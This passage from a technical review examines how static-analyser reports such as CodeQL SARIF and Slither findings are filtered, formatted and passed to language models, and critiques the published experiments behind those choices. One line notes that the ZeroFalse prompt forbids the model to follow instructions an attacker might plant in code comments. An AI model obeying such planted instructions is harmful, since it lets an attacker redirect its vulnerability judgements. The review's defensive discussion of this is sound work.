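Xiong and Zhang ran CodeQL on Vul4J, a collection of 79 vulnerable versions of open-source Java projects, and got 3,426 alerts. For five C and C++ projects, they had 804 alerts left after excluding test files, generated files and findings unrelated to security. The table uses assumed rather than measured sizes for each alert, 500 tokens as a SARIF entry and 60 tokens as a short record without code.

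| | Alerts | SARIF (500 each) | Short records (60 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 79 Java versions | 3,426 | 1,713,000 | 205,560 |
| Java version, mean | 43 | 21,500 | 2,580 |
| Java version, median | 16 | 8,000 | 960 |
| C/C++ project, mean | 161 | 80,500 | 9,660 |

The 79 scans total 1.7 million tokens, which exceeds even GPT-4.1's context window of about a million, but they do not need to be sent together. The raw report on the median Java version would fit easily into a window of 32,000 tokens, so a typical report from this collection does not need filtering just to fit, though filtering may still affect the model's accuracy. But the raw report on the average C/C++ project would overflow a window of 64,000 tokens.

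Attaching code reduces the token saving. If the code added 140 tokens per alert, the 3,426 short records would grow from about 206,000 to 685,000 tokens.

*Wake 5* (Gattermayer and Převrátil, 2026) provides one measurement of how much the format alone can save. It describes an analyser for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The analyser's MCP server returns facts about the code, such as which functions change stored data, as compact plain text. One representative response took 83 tokens as plain text and 199 as JSON. At the same ratio, a 500-token SARIF entry would shrink to about 209 tokens. Getting it down to 60 would also require leaving out content, which can suppress a bug. The ratio comes from a single response that contained no alerts.

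### ZeroFalse, a documented wrapper

*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete system that prepares CodeQL alerts for a language model. Fixed code builds one prompt for each alert, and the model answers once, without calling any tools. Because every alert has its own prompt, ZeroFalse doesn't need to share a token budget between alerts or merge them. However, the Vul4J scans would require 3,426 model calls, one for each alert.

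The system first runs CodeQL's standard security queries and converts each result to a uniform record with the rule or CWE number, location, message and ordered path. It then extracts the code:

1. For each step of the path, it finds the enclosing method and copies the exact source line.
2. If two consecutive steps are in the same method, it adds the lines between them and records definitions and changes of variables.
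3. If the path crosses from one method to another, it adds the method signatures, the calls, and the arguments and return values that carry the tainted data.
4. It saves everything in its original order, in one file per alert.

In the map example, the second rule would recover line 4. The system also labels each step of the path as a source, intermediate step or sink, and adds CodeQL's short description of the expression, such as `getHeader(...) : String`.

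These labels are meant to help the model notice where the program makes data safe, but they can mislead. In an example from the OWASP Benchmark, Iranmanesh and colleagues treat a call to `URLDecoder.decode` as a possible safeguard. URL decoding only turns encoded characters back into the originals, so it doesn't stop an attack. A model that relied on the label could dismiss a real vulnerability.

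The prompt has five parts. The first gives the model's role and an instruction to return only JSON. The second restricts the model to the supplied evidence and forbids it to follow instructions inside the code, since an attacker could plant some in a comment. The third is a rubric of 10 to 20 rules for the CWE in question, listing risky patterns, harmless ones and operations that people often mistake for safeguards. For trust boundary violations, for instance, the rubric focuses on whether the program checks a user's identity and permissions. The fourth and fifth parts are a short checklist and the required output format. The model's answer includes a confidence level of high, medium or low, and the system saves every prompt and response so that people can review them.

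The researchers tested ten models on two sets of CodeQL alerts. The OWASP set had 1,974 alerts, 525 of them false. OpenVuln, which they compiled from seven open-source Java projects, had 58, of which 35 were false. They compared the full prompt with a basic one that contained the rule, message and nearby code. The scores below are F1, with false alarms as the positive class.

| Model | OWASP, basic | OWASP, full | OpenVuln, basic | OpenVuln, full |
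|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.758 | 0.811 | 0.621 | **0.955** |
| Grok 4 | 0.830 | **0.912** | 0.655 | 0.923 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.523 | 0.904 |
| o4-mini | 0.784 | 0.872 | **0.800** | 0.877 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.825 | 0.897 | 0.620 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.893 | 0.861 | 0.590 | 0.793 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.128 | 0.217 | 0.553 | 0.769 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | 0.785 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.655 |
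| DeepSeek R1 | **0.895** | 0.791 | 0.458 | 0.654 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.892 | 0.910 | 0.615 | 0.372 |

On OpenVuln, GPT-5 removed 32 of the 35 false alarms and kept all 23 real vulnerabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro also kept all 23 but removed only 8 false alarms. The researchers attribute its low score to noisy real-world code, but it did better on the same code with the basic prompt, so the full prompt must have contributed.

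F1 is a poor measure here of how safely a model filters alerts. GPT-OSS 20B has the third-best F1 on OpenVuln, but its precision and recall imply that it discarded 5 of the 23 real vulnerabilities along with 33 false alarms. A filter that discarded all 58 alerts would have an F1 of 0.753, higher than nine of the ten models scored with the basic prompt.

The full prompt improved results for seven of ten models on OWASP and nine of ten on OpenVuln. Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that prompts tailored to each CWE work better than general ones, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of tailoring. The full prompt added the annotated path, the rubric and the checklist together, and on OpenVuln it also changed how much code the model received. Some of the benefit came from more prompts fitting in the context window. Mixtral, with a window of 32,768 tokens, failed on 14 overlong prompts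 in the basic version and 7 in the full version.

Both datasets have weaknesses. Two of the seven OpenVuln projects supplied 29 of the 35 false alarms and no real vulnerabilities. The researchers labelled alerts by comparing them with the fix for one known vulnerability, so an unrelated real defect would count as a false alarm. They list 1,449 real vulnerabilities in the OWASP set, although the benchmark has only 1,415 vulnerable programs. The 34 extra cases are all in weak cryptography, so they must have counted some programs twice or labelled some safe ones as vulnerable.

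### Storing the report and letting the model explore it

A wrapper can also save the whole report and give the model tools for reading it in parts. GitHub's *CodeQL Development MCP Server* (2026) works this way, although its main purpose is to help people and models write CodeQL queries. According to CodeQL Development MCP Server's *MCP Server Tools*, it has five tools for SARIF files:

- `sarif_list_rules` lists the rules with their number of alerts, severity and precision rating.
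- `sarif_extract_rule` returns all data for one rule as a smaller SARIF file.
- `sarif_rule_to_markdown` turns this data into formatted text with diagrams of the data flow.
- `sarif_compare_alerts` checks whether two alerts overlap in their source, their sink, any location or the full path.
- `sarif_diff_runs` compares two SARIF files and lists the rules and results that differ.

In the map example, the model would first see that the command-injection rule has one alert. It could then extract the alert and read the eight lines of code with another tool, `read_database_source`. Information is lost only if the model skips these steps, but it has to choose whether to skip them based on the rule's general ratings.

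According to CodeQL Development MCP Server's *Changelog*, the server also automatically saves the SARIF output after an analysis and divides it into separate entries for each rule. The model can later look up an entry, retrieve part of it or compare results between databases. The developers added these functions after version 2.25.1 (March 2026). They also fixed an error that made the comparison tool report a total of zero results, which a model could misread as a clean scan.

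Extracting one rule at a time does not always make the report small. In the data from Sajadi and colleagues, the log-injection rule raised 11,613 false alarms across 99 projects, an average of 117 each. At 500 tokens per alert, this rule alone would take up about 59,000 tokens in an average project. The descriptions of the server's 46 default tools would add 9,200 tokens, at an assumed 200 each. These descriptions alone would be longer than the entire raw report on the median Java version in Vul4J, estimated at 8,000 tokens, so returning everything may use fewer tokens for small scans.

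### Fixed rules, a summarising model or generated code

Fixed rules give the same result every time and use no tokens, and developers can inspect them. But they are poorly suited to the many false alarms that depend on how a particular project works. In one case that Sajadi and colleagues examined, CodeQL correctly reported that a user's input influenced a file path, but only administrators could call the method. A general rule would have to specify how each project marks such methods.

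Filters written after a review of 500 false alarms removed 409 of them (81.8%). On the full set of 20,000 results, the same filters removed only 15.8%. They also discarded 7 of the 56 results that matched known vulnerabilities. Those 56 results belonged to just seven vulnerabilities, so each vulnerability may still have had at least one result left. CodeQL had already missed another 74 vulnerabilities that the ten queries should have covered.

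A model can help adapt such rules. In 50 further cases, the researchers gave a coding agent one false alarm and asked it to change the query so that similar alarms would disappear. Codex and Claude Code each succeeded in 14 cases without help. With a suitable filter as a template, Codex succeeded in 28 and Claude Code in 31. Success meant that the query compiled and removed the given alarm, so these figures do not measure how many real defects the new filters would suppress. Developers can review the finished filter once and then run it without a model.

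The wrapper could instead have a second model summarise the report. This saves space in the main model's context window, but the second model still has to process the full text, and its errors are harder to spot than those of a fixed rule. The closest evidence comes from SAFE, a code-editor plugin for human readers, built by Johnson, Fomina and colleagues and described in *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025). SAFE sends an alert, the surrounding method and the data flow to GPT-4o for an explanation.

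Four security trainers rated the explanations, and 90% of their accuracy ratings were good or very good. But Johnson and colleagues noticed that the explanations implied a vulnerability even when the alert was false. The prompt probably encouraged this by asking the model to explain "the vulnerability detected". In the map example, such a summary could describe every line correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. If the main model received only the summary, it could not check the two keys. The researchers suggest asking the model to validate the alert first, but they did not test this. A wrapper that uses summaries should at least attach the original code.

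The third option is for the model to write a short program that searches the stored report. *JSON Processor*, a component of a toolkit for building agents, does this for any JSON data. It derives a schema of the fields and their types, then gives it to a model with the question and the data, shortened if necessary. The model writes Python code, which the component runs in a restricted environment before returning the answer. On 1,298 questions, this raised accuracy by 3% to 50%, depending on the model, compared with having the model read the answer from the data. The developers recommend it for filtering and counting in large, nested files, but not for looking up a single value.

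These questions did not involve SARIF, but SARIF files are large and nested, and many useful questions about them require counting or filtering. For example, a few lines of Python can compute which files have more than five alerts. But the evidence for whether an alert is real is usually in the source code, not in the report.

Generated code can also suppress alerts. A model might write a program that keeps only results whose `level` is `error`. CodeQL normally stores the level in the rule, so the program could return an empty list, even though the map example is an error. The sample program in JSON Processor's documentation has the same weakness, because it returns an empty text whenever the data lack the expected structure. Stopping with an error that names the missing field would be safer.

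## Controlled tests of how the form and length of tool output affect a model

A response wrapper that filters a report can hide a real bug, so filtering is worthwhile only if its benefit outweighs this risk. The usual argument for filtering is that raw tool output overwhelms a model, which could mean four different things.

A model may fail to use an analyser's output correctly for several reasons. The output may not fit in the context window, or the relevant facts may be hard to find in it, as when one real defect is listed among 42 false alarms. The format may be hard to read, as with the nested objects of a SARIF file. The model may also be unable to do the reasoning in any format. A model that doesn't grasp that two keys of a map hold separate values will misjudge BenchmarkTest00171 even if it sees only the eight lines of code. Filtering makes a report shorter and less cluttered, and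 rewriting can make it easier to read, but neither improves the model's reasoning. Few experiments change one of these factors while keeping the others constant, as they must to show which problem a wrapper solves.

### Questions about large JSON responses

The most direct test is *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* by Kate, Rizk and colleagues at IBM Research (2025). They collected JSON responses from six web services, covering hotels, rental cars, aircraft seats, shoes and company filings, and wrote 1,298 questions about them. Of these, 580 ask for a single value, 394 ask for all entries that meet a condition, and 324 ask for a calculation over several entries. The questions come from 50 templates, so many differ only in names and numbers.

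The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They left out the responses that would not have fitted into a context window of 65,000 tokens, about 20% of those collected, so an overfull window can't explain any of the errors.

A test of output size used records merged into JSON objects of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. As the objects grew, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7% and Mistral Large's by 91%. A further test, at 80,000 tokens, moved the record with the answer through eight positions. The models did better when it came late, and their results varied by 5% for GPT-4o and 75% for Mistral Large. Because the format stayed the same, these tests isolate the effect of surrounding a fact with other data, which depends heavily on the model. The raw CodeQL reports estimated earlier cover a similar range of sizes.

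Kate and colleagues then compared ways of prompting. The model could answer directly or write Python code that extracts the answer, with or without a schema of the data and with or without an instruction to reason step by step. These are the results for seven of the models, without that instruction:

| Model | Direct answer | Python code | Python code, with schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 28.4% | 75.4% | **83.2%** |
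| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.9% | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 70.3% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.0% | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | **70.0%** | 62.4% | 74.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 56.3% | 31.5% | 41.4% |

The study summarises such differences as 3% to 50%, the range given earlier for JSON Processor. Without the schema, however, code lowered the accuracy of three of the 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 4. The effect of code also depended on the type of question. With code, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 46.0% to 74.1% on calculations but fell from 91.4% to 72.6% on questions about single values.

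The model had the same JSON in its prompt whether it answered directly or wrote code, so neither length nor input format explains these differences. Some of them reflect reasoning, since code counts and compares more reliably than a model answering directly. Scoring probably explains another part. When GPT-OSS 120B answered directly, it got 58.3% of the calculations right but none of the 394 filtering questions. The scoring required an almost exact match, and models often added text around the answer. Kate and colleagues also used a more lenient measure that accepts any output containing the right answer. On that measure, direct answers beat code on calculations for 10 of the 15 models with step-by-step reasoning, and for 5 without it. Many models could therefore do the reasoning if they had room to write it out.

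Other errors came from the structure of the data. Hotel responses had three similar fields called `name`, `room_name` and `name_without_policy`, and models picked the wrong one. When a question asked where flight 1406 arrives, a model gave Stockholm, the journey's final destination, instead of Helsinki, where that flight lands. A model could easily make the same mistake with SARIF, because one entry can contain line numbers for the alert itself, every step of the path and related locations.

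The researchers also estimated how much a perfect filter could improve accuracy. They used the code that computes each correct answer to strip the tool response down to what the answer requires, which reduced the average length from 60,968 characters to 5,056. Accuracy rose by 8 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. This is strong evidence that unnecessary content or structure lowers accuracy, but it doesn't show which, because the stripping both removed irrelevant records and simplified the nesting. A real wrapper would also gain less, because it has to filter without the answer and will sometimes remove something the model needs.

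### Whether length itself does harm

When Kate and colleagues enlarged a response, they added both tokens and records that resembled the right one. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the facts needed for a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and filler in between. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. With blank space instead of essays, the accuracy of Llama and another small model, Mistral 7B, still fell by at least 7% on every task.

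Larger models were mostly more robust. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 points on the four tasks, and Gemini 2.0's results ranged from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 6.2. But Claude's score on the multiple-choice questions fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so missing or badly formatted answers probably contributed to the drop.

In a newer study, *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) disputes that length is what lowers accuracy. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked for the code. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5 1.5B stayed at 96% to 100% accuracy up to 32,000 tokens. When the filler was similar sentences with codes for random nouns, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

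That contrast is less informative than it looks, because some of the similar sentences gave the river a different code. Nothing in the text marked which code was correct, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens without such a contradiction, accuracy was 97% to 100%, so sentences that merely looked alike did little harm. Liu could not test this at greater lengths, because every text of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction. The models tested were all small, with at most 3 billion parameters.

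Liu also found that blank space is an unusually harmful filler. On multiple-choice questions, 4,096 tokens of it lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 1.5B from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%. Some of the loss that Du and colleagues measured may therefore come from the strangeness of the input. A SARIF file contains many similar entries about different places in the code, so it is closer to the merged records in the IBM study than to blank space or neutral prose.

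*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) compares how models use the same evidence when it is embedded in a context of up to 32,000 tokens and when it is supplied alone in compact form. Three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters used the evidence much less effectively as the context grew. With the compact version, two Qwen models recovered nearly all of the loss, so their main problem was locating or using evidence in a long text. Gemma3 12B still had a deficit, which a better filter would not remove.

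However, in one of the experiments with false analyser reports (described later), true but irrelevant notes did no measurable harm.

### Source code or a graph of it

In *Representation Matters*, Stoltman, Tang and Cai (2026) tested formats that a program-analysis tool produces. They had the model Qwen3.6-Plus decide whether each of 107 C and C++ functions from 30 real projects contained a particular type of vulnerability. Of these functions, 55 were vulnerable and 52 were safe. More than half of the cases concerned integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number larger than a variable can hold. Most of the others concerned memory that a program frees twice or uses after freeing it.

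The model received the source code, one or more graphs from Joern, or both. The graphs were the syntax tree, the control flow graph and the program dependence graph, which records which statements supply data to others and which conditions decide whether a statement runs. The researchers converted each graph into lines of text with a line number, a node type and a fragment of code, followed by up to 15 dependencies. In the table, accuracy excludes the 5% of responses that contained no valid verdict.

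| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Syntax tree + dependence graph | **83.2%** |
| Syntax tree + control flow graph | 80.4% |
| Control flow graph + dependence graph | 73.8% |
| Source code + all three graphs | 73.5% |
| Syntax tree | 72.1% |
| Source code + syntax tree | 69.3% |
| Dependence graph | 69.0% |
| Control flow graph | 68.0% |
| Source code + dependence graph | 65.7% |
| Source code | 53.5% |

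With source code alone, the model did barely better than chance. Adding source code to a graph lowered accuracy slightly, although it gave the model more information. Stoltman and colleagues call this context dilution.

In one case, a function in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, is safe because it checks that a number is small enough before allocating memory. The model recognised this with all six graph-only inputs, but called the function vulnerable when given source code, either alone or with graphs. In the combined prompts, it focused on a calculation in a different function, `16 + NumberOfPipes * 20`. These prompts were well below the length limit, so nothing had been cut from them.

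The case also shows that the comparison was flawed, because the graphs covered only the function in question while the source text could include other parts of the file. Source-only prompts averaged 34,666 characters, about twice as many as graph-only prompts. The graphs may therefore have helped because they left out the rest of the file, not because a graph is easier to read than code. The study did not test a prompt containing only that function's source code, which would have settled this.

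Length interfered in two more ways. The researchers capped prompts at 50,000 characters, which meant shortening 44% of the source-only prompts but only 11% of the graph-only ones. Their software removed the worked examples first, so longer inputs also came with less guidance. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of format from the effects of burying relevant information in a long prompt and of running out of space.

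The comparison between graphs is cleaner because they all cover the same function. Two graphs did better than one despite making the prompt longer, so extra text can help if it is relevant. But with about 100 cases and a single run each, the gap between the two best combinations is too small to matter. The best input also varied with the type of vulnerability. For memory freed twice, source code with graphs reached 76.2% and graphs alone 64.6%, perhaps because the exact order of clean-up operations is easier to follow in the code.

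None of the prompts contained an alert, so the results apply to how a wrapper presents the code it attaches to an alert, but not to how it presents the analyser's findings.

### Tool output in coding agents

In practice, a model rarely gets a single tool response. Dozens of them can pile up in one conversation. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, were among the first to test how the design of tool output affects such an agent. They ran GPT-4 Turbo on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, and changed one part of the agent's interface at a time:

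| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | **18.0%** |
| Edits without a linter | 15.0% |
| All earlier tool output kept, not just the last five results | 15.0% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines, not 100 | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search results one at a time, not as a list | 12.0% |
| No search tool | 15.7% |

Newer models solve far more of these tasks, so the table is mainly of historical interest, but some of the mechanisms are instructive. The standard search tool lists up to 50 matches. If there are more, it returns none and suggests a narrower query. When the agent could instead step through the matches one by one, it tended to look at every match until the many short outputs, rather than one long one, had used up its budget or context window. It did worse with this version than with no search tool.

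The linter is the only static analyser in this group of experiments. It checks every edit for serious errors, such as broken syntax. If it finds any, the software discards the edit and shows the model selected errors, along with the code before and after the change. Without this check, the model solved 9 fewer of the 300 tasks, a drop of 3 percentage points that could partly be chance. Because the check also blocked bad edits, the drop does not measure how much the wording or brevity of the linter's report mattered.

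*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of handling old tool output, which makes up about 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent turn. On 500 SWE-bench tasks, the agent either kept everything, replaced tool results more than ten turns old with a short placeholder, or had a model summarise the older turns.

| Model | Keep everything | Placeholders | Summaries |
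|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | **17.0%** | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking | 23.0% | 24.6% | **24.8%** |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | **54.8%** | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | **36.0%** |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | **40.4%** | 36.4% | 31.4% |

Placeholders cut the cost by more than half in four of the five configurations, mostly without a clear effect on the number of tasks solved. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that neither placeholders nor summaries significantly reduce performance, but in their results Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse with both when thinking was on, meaning that it generated a chain of reasoning before acting. Summaries also made some runs longer, possibly because they hid signs that the agent was stuck.

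Removing old output mostly saved money and did not consistently raise scores, which suggests that the output had not been overwhelming these models. The result also depends on the agent software. In another agent, OpenHands, a window of ten turns reduced performance drastically, and the researchers had to extend it to 58.

If a static analysis plugin returns a list of 43 alerts and the agent spends several turns on each, a ten-turn window will remove the list long before the agent reaches the end. The agent may then stop early unless it can request the stored alerts again.

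More recent systems shorten a tool's output before the agent first reads it. *Squeez* (2026) describes a small model (2 billion parameters) trained to return the shortest verbatim excerpt that answers the agent's current query. It did this better than larger models without such training. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026) marks each gap with the number of lines removed, like the note on omitted alerts recommended above. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) reports that an agent working on Django, a web framework, failed after reading so many file sections that it overran its context. With filtered files, it finished the task and used 83.3% fewer tokens.

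### When the evidence is missing

A short input can also fail because it lacks the necessary evidence. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) tests a model on security logs, not program analysis. A made-up alert reads only "Suspicious behaviour", and the model has to decide whether an attack took place on a web server. The paper reports a large improvement from a structured workflow, but this isn't evidence against raw output.

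In the workflow, the model is first called to choose up to four ready-made database queries, optionally add one of its own, and search the text logs for keywords. In a second call it summarises the results, and in a third it gives a verdict or requests another round. In the baseline, the model bases its verdict on the alert and a statistical overview of the network events. The researchers ran four models 100 times each on logs from an attack and on logs from a quiet period. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

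| Model | Attack, baseline | Attack, workflow | Quiet, baseline | Quiet, workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 14% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 100% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 63% | 85% |

The workflow could search text logs that the baseline never received, and could find 286 failed logins for one user in them. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* attributes the difference between the workflow and baseline results to structure, on the mistaken premise that the model had "the same alert and the same data". In most baseline runs on the attack, the models answered "uncertain", which was reasonable given so little information. GPT-5-mini gave that answer in every baseline run on the attack, and with the workflow it still called every quiet period uncertain.

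The study shows that a model needs access to the evidence, but it tests none of the four ways raw output could overwhelm a model. Eilertsen and colleagues would have needed a third group of runs with the complete logs in the prompt to test those. The 100 runs also repeat the same two half-hour periods, so they measure how consistent a model is rather than how well it would do on other attacks.

Missing evidence affects static analysis too. *VulnSAGE* (2026) compares the code that two systems collected for the same analyser report of a read past the end of a buffer. The context from LLM4SA, the older system, lacked the function that supplied a file path and the checks a program has to pass before it reaches the faulty line. An attempt to trigger the bug from this context failed, while VulnSAGE's context included both and led to a working test input. The two contexts differ in content, so the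 case provides little evidence about format, but it illustrates how omitting necessary code can prevent a bug from being reproduced. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) attributes many of its remaining missed bugs to truncated input or to control flow that is not explicit in the code, but does not report how many each caused.

### The missing test on analyser reports

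None of these experiments gives a model the same alerts and code in two formats. ZeroFalse's basic and full prompts come close, but they differ in more than format.

A cleaner test would use a set of alerts with known answers and four versions of each prompt. The first would contain a single alert as a short record, with all the code needed to judge it. The second would contain the same information as a SARIF entry, so any drop in accuracy would be due to the format. The third would place the short record among 42 others, to measure the effect of the added alerts. The fourth would present all 43 alerts in SARIF, to check whether the format lowers accuracy more when there are many alerts. If a model fails even on the single short record, the likely cause is its reasoning. Prompts that exceed the context window would need to be counted separately.

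The test should also report results for real defects and false alarms separately. A long report might cause a model to dismiss every alert or accept every alert, and an average over both kinds could hide this.

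## Experiments that compare a model with and without the analyser

The wording and length of an analyser's report matter only if the information in it helps the model. A paired design tests directly whether it does, by giving the same model the same cases twice, once with the analyser and once without, and comparing the answers case by case.

Suppose a model judges 79 pieces of harmless code with and without the analyser. It gets five right only with the analyser and one right only without it. The other 73 are right both times or wrong both times, so they don't help to show which condition is better. If the analyser had no effect, each of the six changed cases would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and a split of 5 to 1 or more uneven would occur about 22% of the time. McNemar's test calculates this probability, and researchers usually call a result significant if it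 is below 5%, which a 6 to 0 split would just achieve, at 3%.

The two arms must also be the same in every other respect. If the arm with the analyser gets extra attempts or better instructions, the comparison measures the combined effect of all these differences. Several of the experiments below have this problem.

### Structural facts in a security audit

The 5-to-1 split above is a real result, derived from figures in Gattermayer and Převrátil's November 2026 paper on Wake 5. In the experiment, three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna, reviewed a production consensus client written in Go. A consensus client is the program a computer runs to help agree on the next block of a blockchain.

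In one arm, the models had an MCP server with eleven tools for looking up facts about the code's structure, such as where a name is defined, where it occurs and which functions call a given function. None of the tools could trace taint or search for vulnerabilities. The server imitates the one in Wake 5 but is a separate program for Go, so the experiment does not test Wake 5. In the other arm, the models had no server or tool descriptions, and the prompt did not mention the tools. In both arms, a second instance of Luna answered research questions about the code.

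Each model worked through 168 cases, of which 128 named a potential issue and 40 were open-ended. The main comparison uses the 134 cases in which every model gave a usable verdict both with and without the analyser. Of these, 55 have a known bug and 79 have no real bug.

| Model | Bugs found, without → with tools | Non-bugs dismissed, without → with | Runs that used the tools | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
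| Sol | 39 → 38 | 69 → 70 | 76.2% | +8.1% |
| Terra | 34 → 32 | 66 → 70 | 32.1% | 0.0% |
| Luna | 32 → 32 | 63 → 67 | 96.4% | +12.7% |

No model found more bugs with the tools. All three correctly dismissed more of the non-bugs, by 1.3 percentage points for Sol and 5.1 for the other two, and their precision rose by 1.3 to 6.1 points. None of the paired differences is statistically significant. Gattermayer and Převrátil interpret the results to mean that structural facts helped the models verify suspected bugs but not discover new ones.

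The evidence that the tools helped with verification is weak. Terra improved as much as Luna, although it called the tools in only a third of its runs. The researchers describe Terra's result as close to comparing an arm with itself, so a gain of four cases may be due to chance. However, all three models changed more verdicts on non-bugs for the better than for the worse, with totals of 14 and 5. If these changes were independent, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time, but the models judged the same 79 cases, so the evidence is weaker than this figure suggests. The comparison also excludes 34 non-bugs, 30% of those in the experiment, because they lacked a full set of usable verdicts.

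"Discover" also describes the experiment only loosely, because three quarters of the prompts already named a potential issue. Recall here therefore partly measures whether a model confirms an issue suggested in the prompt.

With 55 bugs, the experiment could have detected only a large effect on recall and could easily have missed a benefit of a few points. Even if the tools had never caused a model to miss a bug, the model would have had to find six more bugs with them, a gain of 11 points, for the difference to be statistically significant. With the tools, Sol missed three bugs that it had found without them, so it would have had to find twelve new ones, a net improvement of 16 points.

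Two smaller tests also showed no effect. When the models had to write programs that demonstrated ten chosen bugs, the two arms succeeded 11 and 12 times out of 30. When a smaller open-weight model was given only a general request for a deep security analysis, the arms found 6 and 5 of 45 known bugs.

Gattermayer and Převrátil suggest that the tools could not provide the information that matters in an audit, such as whether untrusted input reaches a critical operation. They propose testing taint paths and other security-specific output next. Their results therefore provide little evidence about analysers such as CodeQL, which report suspected vulnerabilities directly.

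A smaller study, *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026), shows a similar pattern more clearly. It compared a language server with ordinary text search by having Claude Opus 4.8 list every call of five functions in a Python library. All the calls the model listed with the language server were correct, compared with 76% with text search, but it found only about two thirds of the existing calls with either tool. The perfect precision is less impressive than it looks, because Xu used the same language server, pyright, to produce the answer key. This also makes it more surprising that the model missed about a third of the calls when using the language server. Xu attributes the missed calls to the agent's lack of thoroughness.

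The language server's benefit depended on how distinctive a function's name was. In a TypeScript web framework, it helped a lot with functions called `html` and `stream`, words that also appear in comments and unrelated code. It made no difference for `decodeBase64`, which text search found without false matches. Text search succeeded every time at renaming a function across several files, while a language server that returned only locations failed in three quarters of the attempts because the agent missed a call. Renaming also involves comments and strings, which a language server's list of references leaves out.

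When they could choose, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 used the language server about as often as Opus did. The three models used it for 0% to 6% of their searches when they had to find the file to change, and for 45% to 57% when they had to list calls. A model may rarely or never use a tool on one task and use it often on another, so an experiment should report how often the model uses it.

### Security alerts in the prompt

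An analyser that reports suspected defects gives the model more direct help than one that only describes the code. In *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development*, Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu (2026) tested this with Slither, an analyser for smart contracts, on 88 contracts with a known defect and 88 nearly identical ones without it. The researchers replaced the names in the original contracts because they often revealed the answer. This change alone lowered the models' average recall from 52.1% to 30.8%.

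They tested 15 models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek Reasoner, Qwen3 235B and GPT-OSS 120B, and ran three of them both locally and through an online service, which makes 18 configurations. One prompt simply requested a security analysis. The other set out steps for the model to follow and, when it included Slither's findings, told the model to try to disprove them. Adding up the published counts for all 18 configurations gives these averages:

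| Prompt | Recall, without → with Slither | False-positive rate, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 30.8% → 37.8% | 23.0% → 23.7% |
| Step by step | 22.7% → 29.4% | 16.5% → 14.3% |

With the simple prompt, all 18 configurations found more defects when given Slither's findings, and the false-positive rate hardly changed. Susan and colleagues report no significance test for these differences. Recall rose here but not in the Go audit, probably because Slither points to specific suspected defects. The two studies also used different models. Susan and colleagues excluded any that cost more than $5 per million tokens, and weaker models have more to gain from help.

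Susan and colleagues are more worried about how closely the models followed Slither. For one version of Qwen3 30B, the number of findings that matched Slither's rose by 354% with the simple prompt. They call this a "stochastic mirror" and warn that such a model does not check the tool's work. However, the same model found 30 defects, up from 17, while its false alarms rose only from 9 to 10. Following Slither mostly improved results on this benchmark, though it would make them worse wherever Slither is wrong.

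None of the five experiments in the study tested Slither alone, so they cannot show whether a model with Slither does better than Slither by itself. Some of the improvement may have come from fewer formatting errors rather than from security knowledge. GPT-OSS 120B returned 53 answers in an invalid format without Slither's findings and 19 with them, and an answer that the software cannot read counts as finding no defects. Even with Slither, the models missed more than 60% of the defects. In one of the experiments with false reports, described later, true notes from an analyser had only a small effect on audits.

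### Alerts as feedback on code the model writes

An analyser can also check code while a model is writing it and send back any alerts for the model to fix. A fair test needs a control arm in which the model revises its code without the analyser, because revision may improve the code regardless of where the feedback comes from.

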